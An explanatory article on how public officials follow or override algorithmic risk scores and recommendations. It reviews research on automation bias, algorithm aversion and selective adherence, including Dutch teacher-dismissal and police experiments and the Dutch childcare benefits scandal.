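# When public officials follow or ignore algorithmic advice: selective adherence and the design of human review

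## What is selective adherence to algorithmic advice?

Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a computer's advice more often when it fits a stereotype or an opinion one already holds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) coined the term in a public administration paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, to describe this tendency in officials who consult software before deciding about other people.

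Software that advises officials has spread through the parts of government that make decisions about individuals. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes, for example, how judges consult risk assessments before they release or sentence a defendant, child services workers use predictive models to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use algorithms to determine eligibility for benefits. Usually a person still makes the decision, and the public body relies on that person to notice when the software is wrong. Whether officials can do this depends a good deal on how they treat the advice.

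Algorithmic advice is a score, flag or recommendation that software gives to the person making a decision. That person is often a street-level official, a public employee such as a police officer or caseworker who decides individual cases with some discretion. Human review requires a person to consider algorithmic advice before it takes effect and allows them to reject it.

### From data to decision

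Suppose Nadia, a cleaner with two children, applies to her city for childcare benefit. Her form gives her income, working hours, address and the name of the nursery. The city runs every form through software that developers built from several years of old applications, each of which an official had checked and labelled accurate or inaccurate. From these, the software derived a weight for each feature of an application, such as a short contract or a recent change of address. It uses the weights to estimate a probability of 0.8 that something in Nadia's form is inaccurate. This estimate is a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of an outcome.

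Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a real model of this type, which the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The report also explains how a score can track ethnicity even when the form has no field for it. A postcode may correlate with nationality or ethnic origin and so act as a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected one.

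In Nadia's city, a red flag with the words "high risk of error" appears on the caseworker's screen when the score is above a threshold of 0.7. Below that, nothing appears. The caseworker doesn't see the 0.8 or the features behind it. The threshold, colour and wording are all design choices. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows its staff much less when they review requests for early payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the software estimates the probability of fraud and refers high-risk requests to an employee. The employee receives no risk rating and isn't told that a model made the referral, and the department mixes in control-group cases. The employee therefore has no visible advice to follow or ignore, though the referral itself may suggest a problem.

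Nadia's file, with its red flag, goes to Tom, a caseworker. One of her payslips shows fewer hours than her form does, but her employer explains in a letter that the workplace closed for a week that month. Her application is accurate, so the flag is wrong. If Tom refuses the benefit, his decision matches the advice. If he pays, he makes an override, which is a decision that departs from the advice. Because the advice was wrong, this is a corrective override. If Nadia had inflated her hours, paying her would still have been an override, but Tom would have rejected correct advice. Tom's adherence rate is the share of his cases in which his decision matches the advice. If he follows 75 of 100 flags, his rate is 75 percent, but the rate doesn't measure whether he rejected the right 25.

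### Why the official keeps the final say

The city could let the software refuse Nadia on its own. Green explains why governments hesitate to do this. Algorithms used in courts, policing and welfare have had high error rates, and many have been biased against women, minorities or people on low incomes. Algorithms also apply the rules they have and cannot adapt to cases nobody foresaw. The software in Nadia's city, for example, had no field for a letter about a closed workplace. People subject to automated decisions also often get no notice of them and no real chance to inspect or challenge them.

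Even without algorithms, street-level officials must treat everyone alike under general rules while also responding to each person's circumstances. Doing more of one means doing less of the other. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen describe discretion as necessary because general rules hardly ever fit the local situation completely, but they also list its risks, from inconsistency to discrimination and corruption. Human review appeals to lawmakers largely because the software is supposed to curb these risks while the official who makes the final decision can still adapt to the case.

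For the review to work, Tom, the official, has to follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, without knowing beforehand which is which. Following all of the advice would make the review pointless, and so would ignoring all of it. Researchers have named several ways officials fall short of this.

### Deference, aversion and confirmation

Automation bias is deferring to an automated system despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, and commission errors when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

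Tom makes a commission error if he sees the red flag and refuses Nadia's claim, either without opening the employer's letter or because he reads it and lets the flag outweigh it. He makes an omission error if another applicant has forged a nursery contract, the software raises no flag, and he pays the claim, although he would have queried the contract without the software. In that case the software showed him no false advice, but he didn't check the contract because there was no flag.

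Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term for people who prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate statistical model. They proposed that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In their example, a driver who chooses a slow detour to work shrugs it off, but may stop trusting a satnav that chooses the same detour. Similarly, one notorious false flag in a benefits office might lead an official to dismiss the next fifty flags.

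Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. The idea is much older than selective adherence and isn't specific to machines. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that the bias is usually unwitting. Unlike a prosecutor who knowingly builds a one-sided case, a person with confirmation bias thinks he is weighing the evidence. Nickerson separates a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated one, in which they favor even a hypothesis they care nothing about, so Tom can misjudge Nadia without wishing her any harm.

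Part of the mechanism is that people overlook how likely the evidence would be if their suspicion were wrong. An observation *D* supports a hypothesis *H* only to the extent that *D* is more likely when *H* is true than when it is false, which means the ratio P(*D* | *H*) / P(*D* | not *H*) must exceed 1. Suppose that 60 percent of applicants who misstate their hours have a payslip that disagrees with the form, and that 50 percent of honest applicants do too, because shifts change. The ratio is 1.2, so the mismatch in Nadia's file is almost no evidence against her. But if Tom already suspects her, he may think only of the 60 percent and treat the mismatch as proof. Nickerson cites psychologists who attribute much of what is called confirmation bias to this habit of considering only one side of the ratio.

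Selective adherence is confirmation bias in how an official responds to advice. The official follows a flag that fits what they already believe and finds reasons to reject one that does not. Congruent advice is advice that agrees with the official's own judgment of the case. The table shows the pure form of each tendency, with careful review for comparison. Real officials will show these tendencies to varying degrees and in combination.

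| | Advice right, congruent | Advice right, incongruent | Advice wrong, congruent | Advice wrong, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | Follows | Follows | Overrides | Overrides |
| Automation bias | Follows | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Algorithm aversion | Reaches the same decision unaided | Overrides | Reaches the same decision unaided | Overrides |
| Confirmation bias, and so selective adherence | Follows | Overrides | Follows | Overrides |

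A careful reviewer follows advice when it is right, while a reviewer who adheres selectively follows it when it is congruent with what they already believe. In the last column, the advice is both wrong and incongruent, so both kinds of reviewer reject it. Tom makes a corrective override there, but he rejects the false flag because he had already made up his mind about the applicant. Corrective overrides alone are therefore weak evidence of careful review.

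Algorithm aversion and selective adherence also lead to the same decisions in every case, so telling them apart requires changing the source of the advice. An algorithm-averse official would accept from a colleague the advice he refuses from software, whereas an official who adheres selectively would resist it from the colleague too. Automation bias is easy to confuse with selective adherence because either could explain why an official follows a wrong flag that he already agreed with. Only his response to advice that conflicts with his own view can distinguish the two.

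### Two forms of selective adherence

So far "fits" has covered two rather different things.

In one sense, advice is congruent when it fits a stereotype about a group. Suppose Tom half believes that immigrants cheat on benefits. A red flag beside a foreign surname then looks plausible to him, while the same flag beside a local surname looks like a glitch, even if the files are otherwise identical. The difference comes from his belief about a category of people, and he may have had no view of the individual before the flag came up. In this case, "congruent" in the table means "in line with the stereotype".

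Officials may also follow advice selectively based on whether it fits their professional judgment of the case. Selten and colleagues use "professional knowledge" to mean the expertise that officials gain from training and experience on the ground. They give the example of a police officer whose software recommends surveillance in one neighbourhood when the officer thinks that others have a much higher risk of crime. An officer who accepts recommendations only when they match a hunch is showing selective adherence, even if no ethnic or social group is involved.

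The two forms should be judged differently. A surname is not evidence that a flag is correct, and an official who treats it as evidence discriminates. Professional judgment may draw on information the software lacks, such as the letter in Nadia's file. An officer who overrides a recommendation because he knows the street may be doing what human reviewers are meant to do, or he may be holding on to a wrong first impression, and an observer would find it hard to tell which. The harms also differ, because adherence by stereotype concentrates mistakes on one group. Adherence by professional judgment need not do that, but it can make the software useless, since officials then ignore the advice whenever they disagree with it.

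In practice, the forms of selective adherence overlap. A caseworker's sense that "something is off" about an application may come from twenty years of reading nursery contracts or from the applicant's accent, and the caseworker may be unable to tell which.

### Where the ideas came from

Research on automation bias began in aviation. The industry had automated its cockpits largely because human error caused so many accidents. Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier, who worked at a NASA research centre, suspected that the automated aids would introduce new errors, and they tested this in the laboratory with simulated cockpit tasks. In one experiment, students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. On some trials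 the aid missed an event, so students could make an omission error, and on others it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, so they could make a commission error. Researchers in health care, which also has a long history of automated aids, took up the same questions.

Research on motivated reasoning, the habit of processing information to reach a preferred conclusion, entered public administration through studies of how people interpret performance figures. Governments publish these figures on the theory that clear numbers help people judge institutions fairly. Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2015) challenged that theory in *Interpreting Performance Information*, arguing that people interpret even unambiguous figures in line with their prior beliefs. *Role of evidence in politics* examined whether more evidence would weaken the influence of prior attitudes among 954 Danish politicians.

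A risk score is also a clear number that looks official, so it was easy to extend the research on performance figures to algorithmic advice. But the two traditions lead to conflicting predictions. Officials will defer to the software whatever it recommends if they resemble the students in the simulated cockpit, but will follow it selectively if they resemble the readers of performance figures. Neither tradition establishes how officials in a benefits office will behave. A pilot who obeys a false warning may well find out within minutes, while a caseworker who refuses an honest applicant may never learn of the mistake.

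### Why a shared bias defeats review

Reviewers are unlikely to catch mistakes they would make themselves. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) raise the concern that when a hiring algorithm is biased against minorities, an overseer with the same bias may perpetuate or even worsen it instead of correcting it.

Selective adherence could make outcomes less equal. Suppose the city's software flags 50 applications from people with foreign surnames and 50 from people with local ones, and ten flags in each group are wrong. Tom overrides one of the wrong flags on foreign surnames and seven of those on local surnames. Nine honest applicants with foreign surnames lose their benefit, compared with three with local surnames. The whole disparity comes from Tom's review, since the software made the same number of mistakes about each group.

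The software's errors might also follow Tom's stereotype, with 20 wrong flags on foreign surnames and still only ten on local ones. If Tom corrects the same proportions as before, he catches two of the wrong flags on foreign surnames and seven of those on local surnames, leaving 18 and three wrongful refusals. His review increases the imbalance between the groups from 2:1 to 6:1, even though it cuts total mistakes from 30 to 21 and the city could truthfully report that human review works.

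Professional judgment can fail in a similar way without any stereotype. Suppose Tom's office has long believed, wrongly, that a short contract is a sign of a false claim. Tom learned this from older colleagues, and the software derived it from the labels those colleagues gave to old files. When the flag agrees with his hunch, he takes it for a second opinion. Because both come from the same mistaken belief in his office, the agreement makes him more confident but no more likely to be right.

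Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach add that the danger grows when the model learns from the decisions people make with it. If Tom refuses Nadia, the city will record her application as another inaccurate claim, and the next version of the software will use that record to assess people like her.

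## Do people follow advice more readily when it fits an ethnic stereotype?

The evidence is thin and conflicting. Most of it comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, Dutch citizens acted on a low score somewhat more often when the person scored had a Moroccan name. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, the difference was reversed.

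Green and Chen's online experiments and Stevenson's study of Kentucky judges had both suggested that a high risk score sways American decision-makers more when the defendant is Black. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore had some reason to expect what they found among citizens. They wanted to know whether something similar happens in ordinary administration, and whether it happens only when the advice comes from software.

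### The teacher-dismissal task

Participants read about three teachers and decided which one should lose their job. The teachers had predicted performance scores of 4, 6 and 8, but their written evaluations contradicted the scores and supported keeping the teacher with the 4. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore counted participants as following the advice if they dismissed that teacher.

The advice has to contradict other evidence in the file, because otherwise nobody could tell which source a participant had relied on. The task therefore measures how people handle such conflicts, which is the situation human review exists for, but not what they do with a score when nothing else in the file conflicts with it. A busy benefits office may see far more files without a conflict.

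Study 1 (605 participants) varied only whether participants were told that the scores came from an algorithm or a human expert. If people defer to software because it is software, they should follow the algorithm's scores more often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference in this study, in study 2 (904 participants) or in study 3 (1,345 civil servants). This is a rather narrow test of automation bias, because two groups that both followed the scores blindly would also show no difference. That did not happen in studies 2 and 3, where about nine in ten participants or more went against the score.

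In studies 2 and 3, the researchers also varied the name of the teacher with the score of 4, showing some participants a Dutch name and others a Moroccan-Dutch one. Raaphorst, Ashikali and Groeneveld (2024) note in *Active representation and equal treatment* that Moroccan and Turkish Dutch people often experience discrimination in the job market, in education and in their dealings with the authorities. If participants held a negative stereotype of Moroccan-Dutch people, they would be expected to follow the low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name.

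The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the 4. The odds of following the advice are the share who followed it divided by the share who did not. The odds ratio, calculated directly from these percentages, compares those odds for the two names. A ratio of 1 means the name made no difference.

| | Moroccan-Dutch name | Dutch name | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
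| Study 2, all participants | 12.3% | 8.6% | +3.7 | 1.49 |
| Study 2, algorithm's scores only | 11.6% | 10.6% | +1.0 | 1.11 |
| Study 3, civil servants | 5.0% | 8.3% | −3.3 | 0.58 |

The odds ratio of 1.49 reflects a modest difference. In two groups of 400 people each, it amounts to about 49 dismissals of the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name and 34 of the teacher with the Dutch name.

### How strong is the result from study 2?

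Chance alone could have produced a gap this large. If the name made no difference, about 8 in 100 such experiments would still show a gap at least this large in one direction or the other (two-sided p = .083), which is above the conventional threshold of .05. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted the direction of the gap. A one-sided test counts only gaps in that direction, which halves the p-value to .042, below the threshold.

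A one-sided test is defensible when theory clearly predicts one direction, as it did here. But choosing one means agreeing beforehand to treat any gap in the opposite direction, however large, as a failure of the prediction. It is then awkward to interpret the reversal in study 3 as a real effect that needs its own explanation. Under a two-sided test of both studies, the reversal is the better supported result. With 1,345 civil servants split about evenly between the names, a gap of 3.3 points has a p-value of roughly .02.

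Study 2 was also too small for the effect it was looking for. A standard formula gives the number of people a researcher needs in each group to detect a difference between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5 percent threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, which means the study should detect a real difference of this size in 80 of 100 attempts. The expression in square brackets measures how much the answers vary from person to person. Because the denominator is the square of the gap, halving the gap requires about four times as many people.

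For study 2, *p*₁ is 0.123 and *p*₂ is 0.086. The bracketed terms sum to 0.1865 and the squared gap is 0.00137, so *n* is about 1,070 people for each name. The published percentages and p-value fit a comparison of about 400 people per name. At that size, power falls to roughly 40 percent, so the study would miss a real gap of 3.7 points more often than not.

Low power also distorts statistically significant results. With 400 people per group, the observed gap must exceed about 4.2 points to pass the two-sided test. If the true gap were 3.7 points, every experiment of this size that passed would have overstated it. Study 2 barely cleared the one-sided threshold of about 3.6 points. Given these data, a reasonable range for the true gap runs from slightly below zero to about 8 points, so study 2 is compatible with anything from no discrimination to quite serious discrimination.

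### Where the gap came from

The result looks even weaker as evidence about algorithms. Among participants who believed that an algorithm had produced the scores, 11.6 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name and 10.6 percent dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name, a difference of two people between groups of 200. Almost all of the effect in study 2 came from participants who believed that a human expert had produced the scores, among whom the gap was nearly 7 percentage points.

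Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether the name mattered more with one source than with the other (a test of interaction). The interaction was not significant, so the study doesn't show whether the gaps differed. Tests of interaction need much larger samples than tests of a single average effect because they compare two uncertain differences. With about 200 people in each of the four groups, the true gap for the algorithm's scores could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points in favor of the Moroccan-Dutch teacher to 7 points against. By the formula above, a researcher would need about 15,500 people per name to detect a gap as small as the one observed for the algorithm's scores.

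This result is consistent with the theory, since selective adherence doesn't depend on whether the advice comes from a computer or a colleague. But it gives little reason to think that officials do this more with software than with other advisers, or that algorithms have created a new problem. If anything, the percentages suggest less bias with a computer's score than with an expert's, but they are much too uncertain to establish that.

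### Bias against the teacher or selective use of the score?

Even a large and highly significant gap would not have shown that participants followed the low score more readily because it fitted a stereotype. They might instead have been more willing to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch name, whatever the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's measure cannot separate these explanations because it records each dismissal as adherence to the advice in both cases.

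Suppose, using invented numbers, that another group of participants had seen only the written evaluations, without scores. In one possible case, 7.7 percent of them dismiss the teacher when he has a Moroccan-Dutch name and 4 percent when he has a Dutch one. Adding a score of 4 then raises both figures by 4.6 percentage points, to 12.3 and 8.6 percent. The advice has the same effect on both teachers, and the gap between them is discrimination that existed without the score.

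In another possible scenario, participants who see no score would dismiss the teacher 4 percent of the time under either name. Seeing a score of 4 would raise that rate by 8.3 points for the Moroccan-Dutch name and by 4.6 points for the Dutch one. The results would again be 12.3 and 8.6 percent, but the whole gap would come from how people used the advice. Study 2 can't distinguish between these scenarios because it only measured dismissals after participants had seen a low score for this teacher.

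The teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name also never had a high score. If people accept a 4 for this teacher because it fits a stereotype, they should be reluctant to accept an 8. An experiment could test this by giving a teacher with either a Moroccan-Dutch or a Dutch name a 4, an 8 or no score, and measuring how much each score changed people's decisions compared with no score.

The difference doesn't matter to the teacher who loses his job, but it affects what the school should do. If the staff were biased before they saw the score, hiding the score or correcting the software will leave that bias in place, and the school needs to address how its staff judge people. If the score gives staff a reason to act on a suspicion they would otherwise have ignored, the way the software presents its advice is part of the problem.

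### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran study 3 shortly after a scandal that had made discrimination by algorithm national news. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, had wrongly accused more than 25,000 people of fraud. It could reclaim the benefit over a trivial mistake, such as a missing signature. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt.

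In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including by using it as an indicator in its risk model. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. In 2022 the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that 70 percent of the victims had a migration background.

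Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as a real example of selective adherence, because officials failed to override negative predictions about minority applicants. It shows that human review can fail on a large scale, but the same outcome could arise without selective adherence. If a model flags applicants without Dutch nationality more often, and officials uphold every flag, the victims will still be disproportionately people with a migration background. The reviewers may also have had little information to work with, since Amnesty International found that the system didn't show them why it had flagged an application.

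To show selective adherence, researchers would need to compare how often officials rejected flags on applicants of Dutch descent with how often they rejected comparable flags on other applicants. The official investigations established that the tax authority had discriminated, but not how much of the discrimination came from the model, the strict repayment rules or the judgment of individual reviewers.

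### Why did civil servants reverse the pattern?

The gaps in studies 2 and 3 differ by 7 points, more than chance would easily produce if citizens and civil servants had the same underlying tendency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. An official who had read for months about families ruined by a risk model might well hesitate to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch name because of a low score.

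News coverage can change how officials treat people, at least in surveys. *Illiberal Norms, Media Reporting, and Bureaucratic Discrimination*, by Stefanie Rueß, Gerald Schneider and Jan P. Vogler, reports a survey experiment with 1,400 caseworkers. According to Zeppelin University's *New Publication in Comparative Political Studies*, the caseworkers came from 60 German job centres and made decisions about unemployment benefit after some of them had seen media reports. Caseworkers discriminated more against Romanian applicants in regions with stronger anti-immigrant sentiment, and negative coverage of alleged welfare fraud reinforced this discrimination. Coverage could also shift support towards immigrant groups that the reports did not portray negatively. None of the reports resembled the Dutch scandal, in which the state wronged immigrants, but the experiment makes it more believable that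 a few months of headlines could change civil servants' answers.

An earlier survey by Raaphorst and colleagues complicates this explanation. In October 2019, more than a year before the parliamentary report and the government's resignation, they asked 3,109 members of the same panel of public employees to rate a client applying for unemployment benefit on a scale from 1 to 7. Each respondent saw one version of the client, whose surname was either de Vries or El Alaoui and who had either vocational or university training. The task involved no algorithm or other adviser.

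Raaphorst and colleagues expected respondents to rate the Moroccan-named client lower, but respondents rated him higher on average than the client with the Dutch name, both for trustworthiness (4.12 against 3.85) and for good intentions (4.24 against 3.95). Ratings of the two clients' knowledge of the rules did not differ significantly. The differences in trust and intentions are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but with so many respondents they are very unlikely to be due to chance. They also remained when the researchers looked only at respondents who dealt with citizens in their work.

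So this panel already tended to favor people with Moroccan names before the scandal reached its height, and without any advice to accept or reject. The comparison is inexact, because rating a benefit client's honesty is a different task from dismissing a teacher, and Dutch newspapers had already begun to report on the affair by October 2019. The scandal may have strengthened the tendency. But if the tendency existed anyway, the scandal can hardly be the only cause of study 3's results, which might have been much the same without it.

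Civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should, which researchers call social desirability bias. A name such as El Alaoui in a survey about fair treatment is a fairly obvious clue to what is being studied, and public employees have particular reasons not to appear prejudiced. This bias could explain the results of both Dutch surveys of civil servants, including why respondents favored the minority instead of treating everyone equally.

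German evidence complicates this explanation. Adam, Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Discrimination against Mobile EU Citizens*, asked 2,974 members of the German public and 779 public administrators to imagine working at a government counter when short of time. Participants saw pairs of EU citizens with identical requests, either for welfare benefits or about missing voting papers, and chose whose to handle first. Both groups put Dutch citizens ahead of Romanians, and fluent German speakers ahead of people with broken German.

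The administrators showed a preference in the survey even though they could see each applicant's nationality. Adam and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would have to justify their choices to a manager. If people had been hiding their real preferences to look good, this should have made them hide more. The warning had no effect, but it was a weak one because the manager was imaginary. Participants may also see less shame in ranking Dutch people above Romanians than in dismissing a teacher with a Moroccan name.

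The same experiment bears on whether officials are simply less prejudiced than other people. Adam and colleagues predicted that administrators would discriminate less than the public, because public service attracts people who want to serve the common good and their training emphasizes equal treatment under the law. They found hardly any difference. This counts against the idea that working for the state removes bias, though the experiment concerned a different country and a different minority, and involved no advice.

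It remains plausible that the particular civil servants in the Dutch panel differ from the citizens in study 2. Panel members volunteer for frequent surveys about work in the public sector. Those who answered the survey by Raaphorst and colleagues were on average 55 years old, with about 25 years in the public sector, and 83 percent had a degree from a university or a university of applied sciences. Only 22 percent of those invited took part. If the respondents in study 3 were similar, they were probably more experienced with official decisions than the citizens in study 2, and perhaps more practised at recognizing what a survey was about.

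Given the 2019 survey, the Dutch civil servants' own habits, sincere or not, explain the apparent reversal better than the scandal alone. The survey can't show which part of those habits would persist at work, where officials aren't being studied and may have forty files to finish. Some of the apparent reversal may also need no explanation, because the result for citizens in study 2 was so uncertain.

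### Follow-ups since 2024

Searches in December 2026 found no published replication of the test with ethnic names. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a rerun of their design with an added accountability condition, but the abstract reports no results. It is therefore still unknown whether the gap in study 2 would appear again in a sample large enough to detect it.

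Related work has started to separate people's own bias from bias in the advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, describes how to build a dataset in which researchers control the bias inherited from historical records, so they can isolate the bias people bring themselves. Advice can also make treatment more equal, as in *Better Together?* (2025), a child protection field experiment in which access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

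The closest study to the missing comparison comes from outside government. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants first stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. They then made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group decided alone, a second had help from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had help from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favored men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

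Unlike Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Gaudeul and colleagues included a group without AI, which shows how much people discriminate when they have no advice. If people accept advice that suits them and resist the rest, their stated preferences should influence their choices more when an AI is present. Gaudeul and colleagues found that preferences influenced choices to the same extent in all three groups.

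The advice changed decisions. People who worked alone tended to favor women, but this tendency disappeared with the fair AI. Those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. On average, biased advice pushed people towards biased decisions, and their own preferences had a further effect.

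Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. That can be true even if participants did not use the advice selectively. Suppose a manager choosing between a man and a woman picks the man 60 percent of the time when she decides alone, and any recommendation makes her 5 percentage points more likely to pick the applicant it favors. She then follows the advice 65 percent of the time when the AI recommends the man and 45 percent of the time when it recommends the woman. This 20-point gap meets the definition of selective adherence, but it comes entirely from her initial preference, since every recommendation had the same effect on her.

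The participants were not officials, and the people they judged did not belong to a group as stigmatized as Moroccan Dutch people, so we can't be sure from this result how a caseworker would respond to an algorithm's flag beside a foreign surname. But the result does show that adherence rates, which are all that study 2 compared, can differ even when people give congenial and uncongenial advice exactly the same weight.

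## Do trained officials trust advice mainly when it confirms their own judgment?

Trained people seem to trust algorithmic advice somewhat more when it agrees with them, but "mainly" is too strong. In an experiment with Dutch police officers, Selten and colleagues found that trust in agreeing and conflicting advice differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and officers still had a fair amount of trust in advice that contradicted their judgment. It is less certain whether a difference this small changes what officers do.

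Advice to the police officers was congruent if it matched what they had learned on the job, whereas advice in the Dutch teacher experiments was congruent if it matched an ethnic stereotype.

### The escape-route experiment

In May 2021, contacts in four local police departments forwarded an online survey by Selten and colleagues to about 400 officers. Of the 152 who responded, 124 completed at least one of three short scenarios, for a total of 294 completed scenarios. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing and showed a map of the area. The officer had to choose which of two locations to go to to help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the suspects' escape routes and recommended one of the two locations.

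The researchers had interviewed police officers in several rounds to learn which locations would seem right to them. The officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by highway in fast cars. In that vignette, advice to wait near the highway entrance was congruent, and advice to block the way into a neighboring town was incongruent. In the burglary vignette, the burglars had fled on a scooter with a German license plate, so the congruent location was on the fastest route to the border.

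Officers saw either the congruent or the incongruent recommendation, with or without a one-sentence explanation, both assigned at random in a 2 by 2 design. The explanation for the highway was that robbers often flee that way. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7 and chose a location. The table gives the mean trust in each of the four groups, with the number of vignettes in brackets.

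| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent recommendation | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |
| Congruent recommendation | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |

Selten and colleagues estimate that officers' trust in a recommendation rose by 0.377 points, about a third of a standard deviation, when it matched their own judgment (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = .003). Trust in recommendations that conflicted with their judgment was still well above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

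The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because the researchers defined congruence by what other officers had said in interviews, and some participants will have disagreed with those officers. When participants rated how well the recommendation matched their own judgment, the congruent groups averaged only about one point higher than the incongruent groups. So the incongruent groups must have included quite a few people who thought the software was right.

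The estimate may also be too high. Officers who received congruent recommendations without explanations reported more general trust in technology than those who received incongruent ones without explanations (5.60 against 5.03). Selten and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter much and suggest that the recommendations themselves may have caused it. But between the two groups that received explanations, whose general trust in technology was almost equal, congruence made a difference of only 0.27 points, about half the difference between the two groups without explanations. With groups this small, the contrast could easily be due to chance.

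### Did trust change what officers did?

The main outcome was trust, and an official can distrust advice and still follow it. Selten and colleagues therefore also tested whether officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to go where it sent them. They were, though the result only just passed the conventional threshold (p = .045). A simpler version of the analysis gives the full equation, in which *T* is the officer's trust from 1 to 7:

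P(follows) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.905 − 0.243*T*))

The equation gives a 57 percent chance of following the advice at the average trust in incongruent recommendations (about 4.87) and a 59 percent chance at the average for congruent ones (about 5.25). The extra trust that came with congruence therefore corresponds to about two more officers in a hundred following the advice.

Congruence between a recommendation and an officer's own judgment may have affected decisions more than its effect on trust suggests, since an officer can choose the highway because it is the obvious place to wait, whatever he thinks of the software. Selten and colleagues tested whether congruence raised trust and whether trust was associated with following recommendations, but they did not directly test whether officers followed congruent recommendations more often. They also did not assign trust at random, so an officer who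 had already settled on the recommended location may have rated the software highly for that reason.

Selten and colleagues also had a fifth group of officers choose between the same two locations with no recommendation. They left this group out of the analysis because it couldn't test any of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. But it could have served as a baseline for measuring what the software added, as the group without AI did in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

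Leaving out the fifth group was one of several departures from the registered plan. The researchers added the hypothesis about trust and following, which makes the p-value of .045 less convincing. They also dropped two hypotheses about whether explanations work differently for congruent and incongruent advice, and changed the statistical method to account for officers who completed more than one vignette. The effect of congruence on trust is also significant with a traditional analysis (p = .007).

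The equation also implies that officers followed the recommendation in about 58 percent of vignettes, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had ignored the software and tossed a coin. They clearly did not routinely defer to the software, but they had never used it before and their choices had no real consequences. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs where people have long worked with highly reliable systems, so the same officers might behave differently after five years of good recommendations.

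### Explanations

In the police experiment, explanations did not significantly increase officers' trust in the software (an estimated 0.133 points, p = .328), though governments and researchers often hope they will. Selten and colleagues conclude that an officer's prior knowledge matters far more than an explanation.

The experiment was too small to support that comparison. The confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, so it includes effects as large as the one estimated for congruence. The two estimates differ by about 0.24 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.36.

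In the table, an explanation added 0.25 points of trust when the recommendation was incongruent with officers' judgment and nothing when it was congruent. This hints that explanations matter mainly for incongruent advice, which would make sense because officers hardly need to be told that robbers use the highway, while a reason to go somewhere else is new to them. The two dropped hypotheses concerned this possibility. Selten and colleagues tested it and found no significant difference (p = .42), but the estimate was again too imprecise to settle much.

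More trust in algorithmic advice isn't always an improvement. Selten and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and other research in which they persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. A better measure would be whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, uses this measure, but its police sample was 12 retired Dutch officers. Serving officers hesitated to take part because of discussions about the EU's new AI Act.

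### Why selective trust is both a safeguard and a problem

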